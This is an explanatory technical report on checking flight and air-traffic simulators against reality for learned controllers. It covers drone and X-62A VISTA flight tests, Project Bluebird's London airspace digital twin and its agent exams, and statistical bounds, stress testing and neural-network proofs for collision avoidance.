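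- Training episodes ended when the aircraft reached its target. In flight nothing ended, so the policy flew past the target and turned sharply to find it again.
- The simulated camera sometimes missed the target but never reported a false one. In one flight, the policy chased what was probably a bird or another aircraft.

After the flights, the researchers also found a serious error in the simulator's physics. Velocity measured along an aircraft's own axes changes when the aircraft rotates, even if its motion over the ground does not. The simulator applied the correction for this to velocities measured along fixed axes, which do not need it. As a result, turning was about twice as hard in training as in reality.

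That error is far larger than the randomisation range, yet the policy still flew. It may have helped that the error made the task harder in the simulator. If it had made turning twice as easy instead, the policy might have learned to start its turns too late. The successful flights therefore do not show that a policy can tolerate every physics error of this size.

The results of the final policy's flights were mixed:

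| Target | Attempts | Successes | How the researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, computer-generated | 6 | 5 | Aircraft passed through the target on video |
| Moving, computer-generated | 8 | 4 | Aircraft came within 3 m |
| Real aeroplane | 6 | 3 | Pilots took over to avoid a collision |

The software calculated where each computer-generated target would appear in the camera image, so those flights tested flying separately from vision. When the target was a real aeroplane, its flight log was corrupted, and the closest distances were estimated from video images. The estimates were no more than about 3, 6 and 8 metres, so the flights do not establish that all three successes met the 3-metre standard.

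These flights are too few to measure a sim-to-real gap. Four successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 80%. In simulation, the rate ranged from 83% when the aircraft started behind the target to 47% when it approached at 45 degrees. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies and discuss only the one that succeeded in flight, so their results also don't show how often training in this simulator produces a usable controller.

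In simulation, the policy outperformed two conventional guidance methods in most conditions. The conventional methods were not flown, so it is not known whether this ranking holds in flight.

### The staged path to flight on the X-62A VISTA

Discovering such faults in flight could be fatal in a fighter. The X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) is an F-16 that a learned policy can fly. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used it for live air combat tests in its Air Combat Evolution programme. Search, an Air Force test pilot, describes a staged build-up before supervised flight.

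Before live flight, teams first run the control software with a simulated aircraft (software in the loop). They then add real flight equipment, such as the onboard computers, while still simulating the aircraft's motion (hardware in the loop). They also use constructive modelling, in which software simulates the other participants.

Each stage replaces part of the simulation with its real counterpart, so each can expose different faults. The table applies this to the faults of the smaller aircraft.

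| Fault | Earliest test likely to expose it |
|---|---|
| Autopilot turns the octorotor towards each waypoint | Software in the loop, with the real autopilot software and settings |
| Elapsed time exceeds its training range | Software in the loop, if someone switches the policy on late |
| Flight data arrive too slowly | Hardware in the loop |
| Simulated propeller torque is too strong | Measurement of the real aircraft, or flight |

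The first two tests would work only if the team rehearsed the flight as it would happen. A hardware test that starts the policy and the clock together would not reveal the problem with elapsed time.

Preparing for live flight is slow. According to *Search*, the programme involved dozens of organisations and months of detailed planning, and training policies for it could take years. A team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology prepared a new type of neural network for live flight within six months. The process also fixed what each policy could observe and control, which limited the alternatives teams could try.

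In the VISTA flights, the policy received the opponent's state directly, as fewer than 100 numbers. In combat, an aircraft would have to estimate that state from its own sensors, which can lose a target or report a false one. The flights could therefore test how a policy manoeuvred a real F-16, but not how it would cope with poor information about its opponent.

A later VISTA project tested a safety filter that could supervise a learned controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the filter repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. As the predicted manoeuvre comes closer to breaking a limit, the filter blends more of the backup's commands with the pilot's, until the backup has full control. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the aircraft within its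 limits on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

The filter was not learned, and in these flights it supervised a human pilot. Its predictions also depend on a model of the aircraft. Suppose a jet is descending at 100 m/s and the model predicts a net upward acceleration of 40 m/s² when it pulls up. The jet would need 125 metres to stop descending. If the real acceleration were 20% lower, it would need 156 metres, so a filter that intervened at the last moment could let it drop 31 metres below the minimum permitted altitude.

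## How is an airspace simulator checked against real traffic?

Developers of learned air traffic controllers compare their simulators with recordings of real traffic. They can't test a controller on the real system, as researchers can by flying a drone, because no authority would let an unproven controller direct a sector full of airliners.

Project Bluebird is an unusually well-documented example. It is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers built a digital twin of London's en route airspace from 19,500 to 66,000 feet. A digital twin is a simulator built from one particular real system's data and updated with it. They use the twin to train and test "agents", their word for any software that chooses instructions for aircraft, learned or not. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A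 framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out the argument and evidence that would show the twin is good enough for this purpose.

### Replaying some aircraft and simulating others

The team has access to records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A NATS tracking system combines radar with ADS-B broadcasts and gives each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed about every six seconds. Other records contain flight plans, controllers' instructions (clearances) and the agreements between neighbouring sectors on where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary. The weather data come from forecasts and a reanalysis of past weather.

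The user chooses one or more sectors to simulate. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. The twin computes an aircraft's motion from the moment it enters a simulated sector until it leaves the airspace.

Replaying recorded traffic gives the agent realistic arriving traffic, but the replayed aircraft cannot react to what the agent does. If an agent hands over an aircraft two minutes late, a human controller in the next sector would adjust the traffic around it. In the simulator, that traffic flies as recorded unless a person or another agent controls the next sector too.

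### Giving each aircraft its own descent

The twin's aircraft model starts from BADA, the industry-standard performance model. Leaving aside a correction for air temperature, BADA calculates the rate of climb or descent as

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\frac{(F-D)\,V}{m\,g}\,f$$

where *F* is thrust, *D* is drag, *V* is true airspeed, *m* is mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The factor *f* sets how much of the energy goes into changing height and how much into changing speed.

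For example, a 60-tonne airliner flying at 220 m/s with 5 kilonewtons of thrust and 35 of drag descends at about 2,200 feet per minute when *f* equals 1. If the drag is 10% higher, it descends at about 2,460 feet per minute and completes a 26,000-foot descent more than a minute sooner.

BADA uses one set of values for each aircraft type. The twin replaces the drag in descents with

$$D(h)=\mu(h)+\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

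Here μ(*h*) is the average drag at altitude *h*. The functions φ<sub>*i*</sub> describe typical ways in which descents differ from this average, and the researchers extract them from past flights. The weights α<sub>*i*</sub> set how strongly each difference appears in a given flight. The researchers fit a probability distribution to the weights for each aircraft type. They correct airspeed in the same way, and in climbs they correct thrust instead of drag.

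The twin draws a set of weights for each aircraft when it appears, so the aircraft's differences from the average persist throughout the descent. This is more realistic than adding new random errors every few seconds, which would largely cancel out. The corrected drag also absorbs differences in aircraft weight and airline procedure, which radar data do not show, so it is not a measurement of real drag.

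### A simulated pilot and a hidden wind

A simple program stands in for the pilot. It receives each clearance and can wait before changing the aircraft's targets. Users can also have it simulate a misunderstood instruction. A 10-second delay in starting a descent at 2,000 feet per minute leaves the aircraft about 330 feet higher than an instant response would. The published validation figures include no comparison of the program's delays with those of real pilots.

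The twin also uses separate forecast and "true" winds. Agents can request the forecast, but they can't see the true wind, which moves the aircraft. They therefore lack the advantage that Rodionova and colleagues gave their basic planner when they tested it in the same wind it had used for planning.

The separation helps only if the two winds differ. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, note that users can switch the wind off for agents that cannot handle it. A good result in the twin is therefore evidence of robustness to forecast errors only if the test included those errors.

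### Four comparisons, each isolating an error

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top-level claim to sub-claims, assumptions and evidence. Keane and colleagues' top-level claim is that the twin has enough accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses, which are training and testing agents in real sectors and in the exercises that NATS sets its trainee controllers. They do not claim in this case that any agent is safe.

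Keane and colleagues divide the argument into four strategies:

| Strategy | What they compare | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Processed data with real operations | A clearance has the wrong label |
| Virtual environment | The twin's replay with the processed data | Positions between six-second updates are missing |
| Trajectory prediction | Simulated flights with the replay | The model descends too slowly |
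| Use by agents | Messages sent with messages received, and agents with human standards | A command arrives late or twice |

For an aircraft's position *x*, the first three comparisons add up to the total error:

$$x_{\text{sim}}-x_{\text{real}}=(x_{\text{sim}}-x_{\text{replay}})+(x_{\text{replay}}-x_{\text{data}})+(x_{\text{data}}-x_{\text{real}})$$

The simulation and the replay both move in six-second steps, so the effect of those steps cancels in the first bracket and appears only in the second. A team that compared simulated flights only with the replay would miss this effect.

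The strategies must be applied in order, because an error in the data can look like an error in the aircraft model. Suppose a controller tells a pilot to descend "when ready" and the pilot waits two minutes. The system often records the instruction by default as "descend now". The simulated aircraft then descends two minutes earlier than the one in the replay, which makes the trajectory model look wrong.

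The team uses radar to measure how long each aircraft waited, and relabels the clearance if necessary, because checking the radio recordings of millions of clearances would take too long. This is sensible, but it may also relabel some cases in which a pilot was slow to obey, which would make pilots look more prompt in the data than they are.

The strategy for the virtual environment also covers invented traffic, which a language model generates from a written request. Keane and colleagues require a perfect score on checks such as whether the scenario has the right number of aircraft, and GPT-5 reached that score after automatic feedback on its mistakes. These checks show that the scenario matches the request, but showing that it resembles real traffic requires a comparison with recorded days or sectors.

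### Boeing 737-800 descents

The most detailed published evidence covers descents of the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in this airspace. Descents are the hardest phase of flight to predict because they depend heavily on airline and airspace procedures.

The researchers started simulated aircraft from real positions, gave them the recorded clearances and compared their motion with what the real aircraft did. They used the average values of the learned corrections, which give one prediction per flight. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* reports the mean absolute error, the average size of the error regardless of its direction, for one week in July 2019:

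| Quantity | Twin | BADA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed | 16.77 knots | 22.95 knots | 27% |
| Rate of descent | 566 ft/min | 1,009 ft/min | 44% |

(Calibrated airspeed is the airspeed that pilots read from their instruments, corrected for instrument errors.)

A constant error of 566 feet per minute would put an aircraft 1,000 feet from its predicted altitude after 106 seconds. BADA's larger error would do so after 59 seconds. Real errors change direction during a descent, so the altitude error usually grows more slowly.

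The twin is clearly better than BADA here, but BADA is a weak standard for descents. BADA's values come from reference performance figures for each aircraft type, while the twin's model learned from flights in the same airspace. Keane and colleagues treat beating BADA as a minimum requirement, and meeting it does not show that an error of 566 feet per minute is small enough for the twin to be used to test an agent.

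The choice of test week also limits the evidence, because it falls within the training period that Keane and colleagues give, July to September 2019. If some of the week's flights were also in the training data, the reported errors are too low. Even if none were, the test does not measure how well the model predicts traffic in winter or under the procedures airlines use today. The researchers also used reanalysed wind, while a live system would have only a forecast, which would increase the errors in predicted position.

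### Comparing the spread of real and simulated descents

An agent needs to train on a realistic variety of descents, so the researchers also compared the distribution of randomly sampled simulated descents with that of real flights held out of the training data.

One of their measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of aircraft that have finished descending by time *t*. The KS distance is the largest gap between the simulated and real shares:

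$$D_{KS}=\max_t\big|F_{\text{sim}}(t)-F_{\text{real}}(t)\big|$$

The simulated and real shares of descents that had reached the bottom by a given time differed by at most 15.8 percentage points.

They also calculated the Wasserstein distance, which is the total area between the two curves:

$$W=\int\big|F_{\text{sim}}(t)-F_{\text{real}}(t)\big|\,dt$$

With equal numbers of simulated and real flights, this is the average difference between the two sets of times after both are sorted from shortest to longest and paired in order. For the 737-800, it was 31.8 seconds.

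The invented times below show why it helps to report both.

| | Descent times (seconds) | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 600, 700, 800, 900 | – | – |
| Simulator A | 620, 720, 820, 920 | 0.25 | 20 s |
| Simulator B | 600, 700, 800, 1,300 | 0.25 | 100 s |

Simulator A is slightly slow for every flight, while simulator B is right for three flights and badly wrong for one. The KS distance cannot distinguish them because it measures only the largest gap between the shares, not how long the gap lasts.

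Keane and colleagues report both distances for other features of the same descents. The transition is the altitude at which a descending aircraft switches from a fixed Mach number to a fixed calibrated airspeed.

| Quantity | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed above the transition | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Calibrated airspeed below the transition | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
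| Rate of descent above the transition | 0.145 | 180 ft/min |
| Rate of descent below the transition | 0.149 | 187 ft/min |
| Time to bottom of descent | 0.158 | 31.8 s |

The Wasserstein distances for airspeed are under 5 knots, although the average error for a single flight is nearly 17 knots. Both can be true because a simulator can produce the right mixture of fast and slow aircraft without predicting which ones will be fast. A realistic mixture may be enough for training an agent, but an agent that follows live traffic also needs accurate predictions for each flight.

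Keane and colleagues plan to check whether the model's 95% ranges contain the real value 95% of the time. They also want to limit the width of the ranges, since a model can pass that check by making every range very wide.

These distances also don't measure how the errors of different aircraft are correlated. Two aircraft from one airline that follow the same descent procedure probably differ from the average in the same way, so the spacing between them stays roughly as predicted. The twin draws each aircraft's descent independently, so it may exaggerate changes in spacing, which would penalise agents that keep aircraft close together.

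### Why there is no pass mark

Keane and colleagues set no fixed threshold for either distance, and no regulator has set one for them to meet. BADA cannot serve as a benchmark because it predicts a single descent rather than a distribution, and they expect a suitable threshold to depend on the aircraft type, the number of flights and the shape of the distribution. For now, they check whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones.

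A standard significance test does not solve the problem, because its result depends on the number of flights. With 100 real and 100 simulated flights, two samples from the same distribution would have a KS distance above about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so a distance of 0.158 would pass. With 1,000 of each, the limit falls to about 0.06 and the same distance would fail. Some difference always exists, and the test shows whether there is enough data to detect it.

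A more useful threshold would be based on the decisions the simulator has to support. An aircraft climbing or descending at 2,000 feet per minute covers 1,060 feet in 31.8 seconds, slightly more than the vertical separation minimum. A shift of that size hardly matters for forecasting how many aircraft will enter a sector in the next hour, but it could matter a great deal when comparing two agents that let aircraft cross with little room to spare. Neither distance shows whether the twin would rank those agents correctly.

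### Are the thresholds for training exercises too loose?

The twin also reproduces the exercises from NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers, which uses a fictional sector called Medway. For the agents to sit the same exam as the trainees, aircraft in the twin have to move as they do in the college's simulator.

The researchers issued the trainees' recorded clearances at the same times in the twin and compared the aircraft's positions every six seconds. College instructors suggested error limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically. In all 31 practice exercises, the average errors were well below both.

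These limits are half the separation minima, so errors in two aircraft could together use up the whole minimum. For example, two aircraft that pass 5 nautical miles apart in the college's simulator would collide in the twin if each were 2.5 miles closer to the other there. To guarantee 5 miles between them in the twin despite such errors, they would have to pass 10 miles apart in the simulator.

Averaging makes the limits even looser. An aircraft that is 10 nautical miles out of position for five minutes of a half-hour exercise, and in exactly the right position for the rest, has an average error of 1.7 nautical miles, which is within the limit. Averaging over every aircraft and every run, as the researchers did for the practice exercises, can hide even larger errors.

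The instructors chose these limits because they considered smaller discrepancies unlikely to change which aircraft come into conflict in the exercises. This is plausible because the college designs the exercises by hand, and probably makes the intended conflicts obvious and keeps the other aircraft well apart. The reasoning would not apply to real traffic, which includes many borderline cases.

Carvell and colleagues report a stricter check for the three exam exercises. They describe the same limits as a maximum error and count how many aircraft stayed within them.

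| Exam exercise | Runs | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error | Aircraft within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 NM | 10 ft | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 NM | 32 ft | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 NM | 37 ft | 92.1% |

The average errors are about a tenth of the limits or less, so the loose limits matter little for most aircraft. But exercise 3 has the smallest average horizontal error and the most aircraft outside the limits, so a small average does not rule out large errors for some aircraft. The researchers checked those aircraft by hand and found that they would not significantly affect the exercise, for example by creating or removing a conflict. They left out aircraft that received clearances the twin does not use.

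These checks all compare one simulator with another. They are good evidence that the agents and the trainees faced nearly the same exam, but they do not show that aircraft in either simulator behave like real ones. The college's simulator has no random variation between aircraft, and for these exercises the twin copies that simulator instead of using the probabilistic model. The exam therefore did not test how agents cope with unpredictable climbs and descents.

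### Unsafe technique without a loss of separation

Carvell and colleagues gave two agents the exam. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers. Falcon plans a route and a set of altitudes for each aircraft, then improves them with an optimisation algorithm. Neither is a learned controller. The project has also trained agents by reinforcement learning, but Carvell and colleagues did not assess any of them.

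Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen, while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then gave an overall grade for four skills. (The exam left out radio communication and human factors, which trainees also have to pass.)

| Agent and exam date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, planning, controlling |
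| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four skills |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, planning, controlling | Safety |

Falcon failed on safety although it had no loss of separation in any exercise. The assessor found several situations in which it had not ensured safety. Hawk also kept its aircraft apart, but its safety comments record one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

Ensuring separation means issuing clearances that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. In the earlier example of an airliner climbing through another's altitude, the cautious policy did this by stopping the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until that aircraft had passed. The riskier policy relied on the predicted climb rate, so if the airliner had climbed slowly and its radio had failed, nothing would have prevented a conflict. A controller can also ensure separation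 by first putting the two aircraft on headings that keep them apart.

Counting losses of separation misses this kind of risk, especially in a simulator where every aircraft climbs as expected. Three half-hour runs without a loss are also too little data to rule out a true rate as high as about two an hour. To detect unsafe technique automatically, the twin has a separate measure that projects flights forward with wide margins for uncertainty and checks whether they would stay apart without further instructions.

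The instructors' judgements are reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.59, far higher than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The instructors agreed about as well on agents as on trainees. They can still disagree over close cases at this level of correlation, so a small difference between two agents' grades would mean little.

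Computing time also affected the January results. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with an exam in real time. The agent then sometimes struggled with long-term planning, and failed. This problem would not have appeared if the simulated clock had stopped while the agent computed.

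Later observations were also mixed. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to comment aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk reacted to an aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots, a rate that would take 25 minutes to close a gap of 5 nautical miles. An agent can be too cautious in cases like this and still use unsafe technique in others, so making it more cautious overall would not necessarily fix its safety grade.

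### What the twin leaves out

The researchers list several gaps:

- The twin represents the lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form.
- It does not support holding patterns, or clearances that depend on a condition, such as slowing down 12 miles before a waypoint.
- It treats an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.
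- It does not use an aircraft's recent radar track to improve predictions for that aircraft.
- Users have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand.

Some of these differences could favour one agent over another. If two real pilots are told to fly at 250 knots or greater, one may choose 250 and the other 280. In the twin, both fly at 250 and the distance between them hardly changes. This probably favours agents that leave little space between aircraft.

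Keane and colleagues say they do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use. Their assurance case is a plan of the evidence they need, and they are still working on it. The team has released an open-source version, Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, so other researchers can now examine part of the system. Outsiders can compare agents in it, but they probably cannot repeat the validation against NATS's records because the release plans excluded proprietary and licensed components.

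### Can the twin and an agent be assured separately?

Keane and colleagues assume that the twin and the agents can be assured separately, but leave the question open. Separate assurance would be much more convenient, because the team could validate the twin once and use it for any agent, instead of repeating the work whenever an agent changed.

The agent's decisions determine which situations the twin has to simulate, but the team can validate the twin only against recorded traffic, which human controllers managed. Suppose controllers rarely change an aircraft's rate of descent halfway down, but a learned agent does so often because it works well in the twin. The agent then depends on a part of the aircraft model that few recorded flights have tested. The twin could be accurate on average for human-controlled traffic but wrong in the cases where this agent appears to perform well.

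Keane and colleagues propose defining the range of conditions in which the twin's predictions are reliable, and alerting the agent when traffic leaves that range. This would reduce the problem if the range covers the agent's clearances as well as aircraft positions and speeds. The team would still need to check whether each new agent's decisions stay within the range, so at least some of the assurance would have to cover the twin and the agent together.

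### The planned live shadow trial

In a shadow trial, an agent receives live traffic data but its commands go only to simulated aircraft. Project Bluebird planned one for 2026. According to Karp and Iannotta, data would flow only from the operations centre to the digital twin, and the team would compare the agent's performance with that of the human controllers on duty. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled one sector over London while human controllers handled the sector above it. The Turing Institute called the results promising.

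A search in early December 2026 found no published results from the live trial, although the team has a live data feed. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) reports two awards for the project but does not mention a trial. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* discusses assurance using a hypothetical scenario in which a learned agent has passed the exam and is advising a controller on live traffic.

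A shadow trial would test things that recorded data cannot, such as whether the agent keeps up and copes with late or missing live data. The agent would also have to rely on real forecasts. However, the trial can check simulated flights against real ones only until the agent and the human controller make different decisions. If the agent turns a simulated aircraft by 20 degrees while the real one flies straight on, both at 450 knots, they are 13 nautical miles apart after five minutes. Once their paths diverge, radar data cannot show whether the simulated aircraft is moving realistically.

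This also complicates the comparison with human controllers, because their results come from real aircraft and the agent's come from simulated ones. If the simulated aircraft are easier to control, the agent will look better than it is. The team could reduce this bias by also running the human controllers' clearances through the twin, so that both sets of decisions are tested on the same simulated aircraft. Comparing these simulated flights with the real ones would also show the twin's error under human control. The comparison with the agent would still be slightly unfair to the humans, who chose their clearances for the real aircraft and could not correct them when the simulated ones behaved differently.

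## Can stress tests, proofs and statistics make up for an imperfect simulator?

Even when a simulator closely matches recorded traffic, a developer may not know how often a controller fails in it, because serious failures are rare. Most methods for finding rare failures or ruling them out show only how the controller behaves in the simulator, so applying their results to real flight requires further assumptions or data.

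### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a controller fails in each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3% limit given earlier for the drone planner RMADER, which had no collisions in 100 runs, comes from this calculation. To support a target of one accident in ten million flight hours, a developer would need 30 million accident-free hours. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) cites a stricter aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take three billion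 failure-free hours to support.

Flying thirty million test hours is impractical, but simulating them is feasible. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time would take 30,000 hours on one computer, or 30 hours on 1,000 computers. The trials must be independent, though, so replaying the same 100 scenarios adds no evidence if the simulator has no randomness.

The limit applies only to risk in the simulator. The late-acting controller in the earlier example never failed with 2 seconds of latency but failed often with 3. A billion runs at 2 seconds would have given a tiny upper limit without revealing the failures at 3 seconds.

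Developers can reduce the computing with importance sampling, the weighting of encounters described earlier. Suppose a sudden manoeuvre by the intruder occurs in one encounter in 100,000, and the controller fails only in those encounters. If a developer simulates 1,000 of them and 40 end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the estimated risk is 0.04 × 0.00001, or four in ten million. Random sampling would need about 2.5 million encounters to produce one such failure on average. But the estimate depends directly on how well the encounter model represents a rare event, for which it has the least data. If real pilots make the manoeuvre three times as often as the model assumes, the real risk is three times the estimate.

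### How far apart can simulated and real risk be?

A general bound on the difference starts from the error in a single time step. For a given state and command, the simulator and reality each have a probability distribution over the next state. The *total variation distance* between these distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose this distance is at most ε for every state and command, and that a flight lasts *T* steps.

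Now imagine a series of hybrid flights. In hybrid *k*, reality determines the first *k* steps and the simulator determines the rest. Hybrid 0 is therefore fully simulated and hybrid *T* is fully real. Neighbouring hybrids differ in only one step, so their accident probabilities *P<sub>k</sub>* differ by at most ε. Adding up the *T* changes gives

$$|P_{\text{real}}-P_{\text{sim}}|\le\sum_{k=1}^{T}|P_k-P_{k-1}|\le T\varepsilon$$

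With ε = 0.001 and 300 one-second steps, the bound is 0.3. Under this bound, a controller with no accidents in the simulator could still have a real accident probability of up to 30% over five minutes. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would require an ε of about 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, which is far too small to measure from flight data.

A better derivation would not help much. Suppose the simulator leaves out a fault that has a 0.1% chance of occurring each second and always causes an accident. Then ε is 0.001, and the real risk over 300 seconds is 26%, even if the simulated risk is zero.

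Total variation also ignores how far apart two states are. If a deterministic simulator always puts the aircraft a millimetre too far east, it never predicts the exact state, so ε equals 1, just as it would for an error of a kilometre.

### What tighter assumptions buy

A much better bound is possible if reality never makes any next state more than slightly likelier than the simulator does. Let the real probability of each next state be at most 1 + δ times the simulated one. The probability of a whole flight path is a product of *T* such probabilities, so

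$$P_{\text{real}}\le(1+\delta)^T\,P_{\text{sim}}$$

With δ = 0.001 and *T* = 300, real risk is at most 1.35 times simulated risk, so a simulated risk of one in ten million would mean a real risk of at most 1.35 in ten million.

The assumption is hard to verify. It fails completely if the simulator gives zero probability to something that can happen, such as spoofed satellite signals. It can also fail when the simulator looks accurate. If position errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 metres in the simulator and 11 metres in reality, errors above 50 metres in a given direction are almost ten times as common in reality.

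Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, study how much a small change in a model can alter the probability *p* of a rare event. A standard bound on the relative change grows in proportion to 1/√*p*, which makes it useless when *p* is small. Theirs grows much more slowly. If the uncertain quantity is the average of a normally distributed disturbance, their bound on the relative change, per standard deviation of shift, works out as

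$$\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$$

For *p* = 10<sup>−7</sup> this is 5.7, compared with about 3,200 for the standard bound. If the average gust in a simulator is wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation, a single gust can raise a risk of one in ten million by at most about 77%. But small errors accumulate, and the same error in 300 independent gusts in a row can raise that risk to roughly one in 4,000.

Another option is to assume a limit on the simulator's error in distance. Suppose the simulated distance between two aircraft is never wrong by more than 50 metres, and an NMAC means passing within 150 metres. Every real NMAC must then correspond to a simulated pass within 200 metres. If 10 simulated encounters per million come within 150 metres and 40 within 200 metres, the real NMAC rate is at most 40 per million, before allowing for sampling error.

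This is easy to calculate and gives a useful answer, but a fixed limit is hard to justify for a controller that chooses between separate advisories. A position error of a few metres can change "turn left" to "turn right", and then the simulated and real paths move far apart.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a controller could fail, instead of waiting for failures to appear at random. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X.

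The method uses reinforcement learning, but here the learner controls the environment and tries to make the controller fail. It chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, which determine how the pilots fly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives the reason for using seeds: the simulator combines sensor, aircraft and pilot models, and controlling every part directly would be complicated. The reward is

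$$r=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in an NMAC}\\-d & \text{if it ends without one}\\\log\rho & \text{at each earlier step}\end{cases}$$

where *R<sub>E</sub>* is a bonus, *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft and ρ is the likelihood of that step. The distance penalty guides the search towards near misses. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the search prefers a failure that needs one manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 1,000 to one that needs two independent manoeuvres of 1 in 100 each.

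Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18. They also searched from 100 situations with three aircraft and found NMACs in 25. Each search tried many variations and kept the worst, so these counts are not failure rates. A search that finds no NMAC also doesn't show that the situation is safe.

The failures were more informative than the counts. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's response delay, so an aircraft told to climb started climbing from below the other. In one three-aircraft encounter, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two. All three then received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The development teams for ACAS X and TCAS were already working on this fault, which a simulator with only pairs of aircraft could not show.

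A variation called differential stress testing runs two controllers in parallel and looks for encounters in which only one of them fails. From 2,700 starting situations, Lee and colleagues found 28 paths on which ACAS X had an NMAC and TCAS did not, and the reverse search found 39 on which only TCAS had one. ACAS X tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

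ACAS X was still safer overall, with between 17% and 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS in three large sets of simulated encounters. The differential search identifies the kinds of encounters that would have to become more common for that ranking to reverse, and a developer can compare them with real traffic.

The search can only find failures that the simulator can produce. In these tests, the sensors had no noise and every pilot complied exactly 5 seconds after a first advisory and 3 seconds after later ones. Lee and colleagues suggest making the sensors and pilot responses random in future. To test the sim-to-real gap, a developer could also have the search vary delays and position errors, and look for the most likely combination that makes the apparently safer controller fail while the other succeeds.

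### Checking the network is easier than checking the flight

A proof can cover every situation within its assumptions, including those no simulation tried. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, has become a standard test case. It issues turn advisories from lookup tables that take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, which take up about 3 megabytes in total, to imitate an early version of the tables.

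Many proofs about these networks concern a single decision. For example, if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network should advise a turn. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes ten such properties, which amount to 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. A network could pass them all and still cause a collision, for instance by alternating between advising left and right turns.

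*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader guarantee, that a network combined with stored corrections always reproduces a lookup table at its grid points. The study compared networks with the tables of two simplified systems at every grid point and stored the table's advisory wherever a network differed. The networks matched the tables for at least 97% of the points, so the corrections take up little space. However, any danger in the table remains, including danger caused by a poor model of pilots or intruders.

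### Proving that no collision is reachable

Reachability analysis follows the consequences of decisions through the whole encounter. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied it to two notional systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. The method works as follows:

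1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in it.
3. For each advisory, calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach one second later.
4. Repeat until an NMAC cell becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the set of reachable cells stops changing without including a near mid-air collision (NMAC), this proves that none is possible under the assumed motion. The calculation deliberately includes some cells that the aircraft could not really reach, so a failed proof does not show that an NMAC is possible.

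Julian and Kochenderfer proved VerticalCAS safe, assuming the intruder flies level and the pilot responds at once. The proof still held when accelerations differed from their assumed values by up to 5 ft/s², but at 5 ft/s² it guaranteed only 101 feet of vertical separation, just above the 100-foot NMAC threshold. The proof failed at 6 ft/s².

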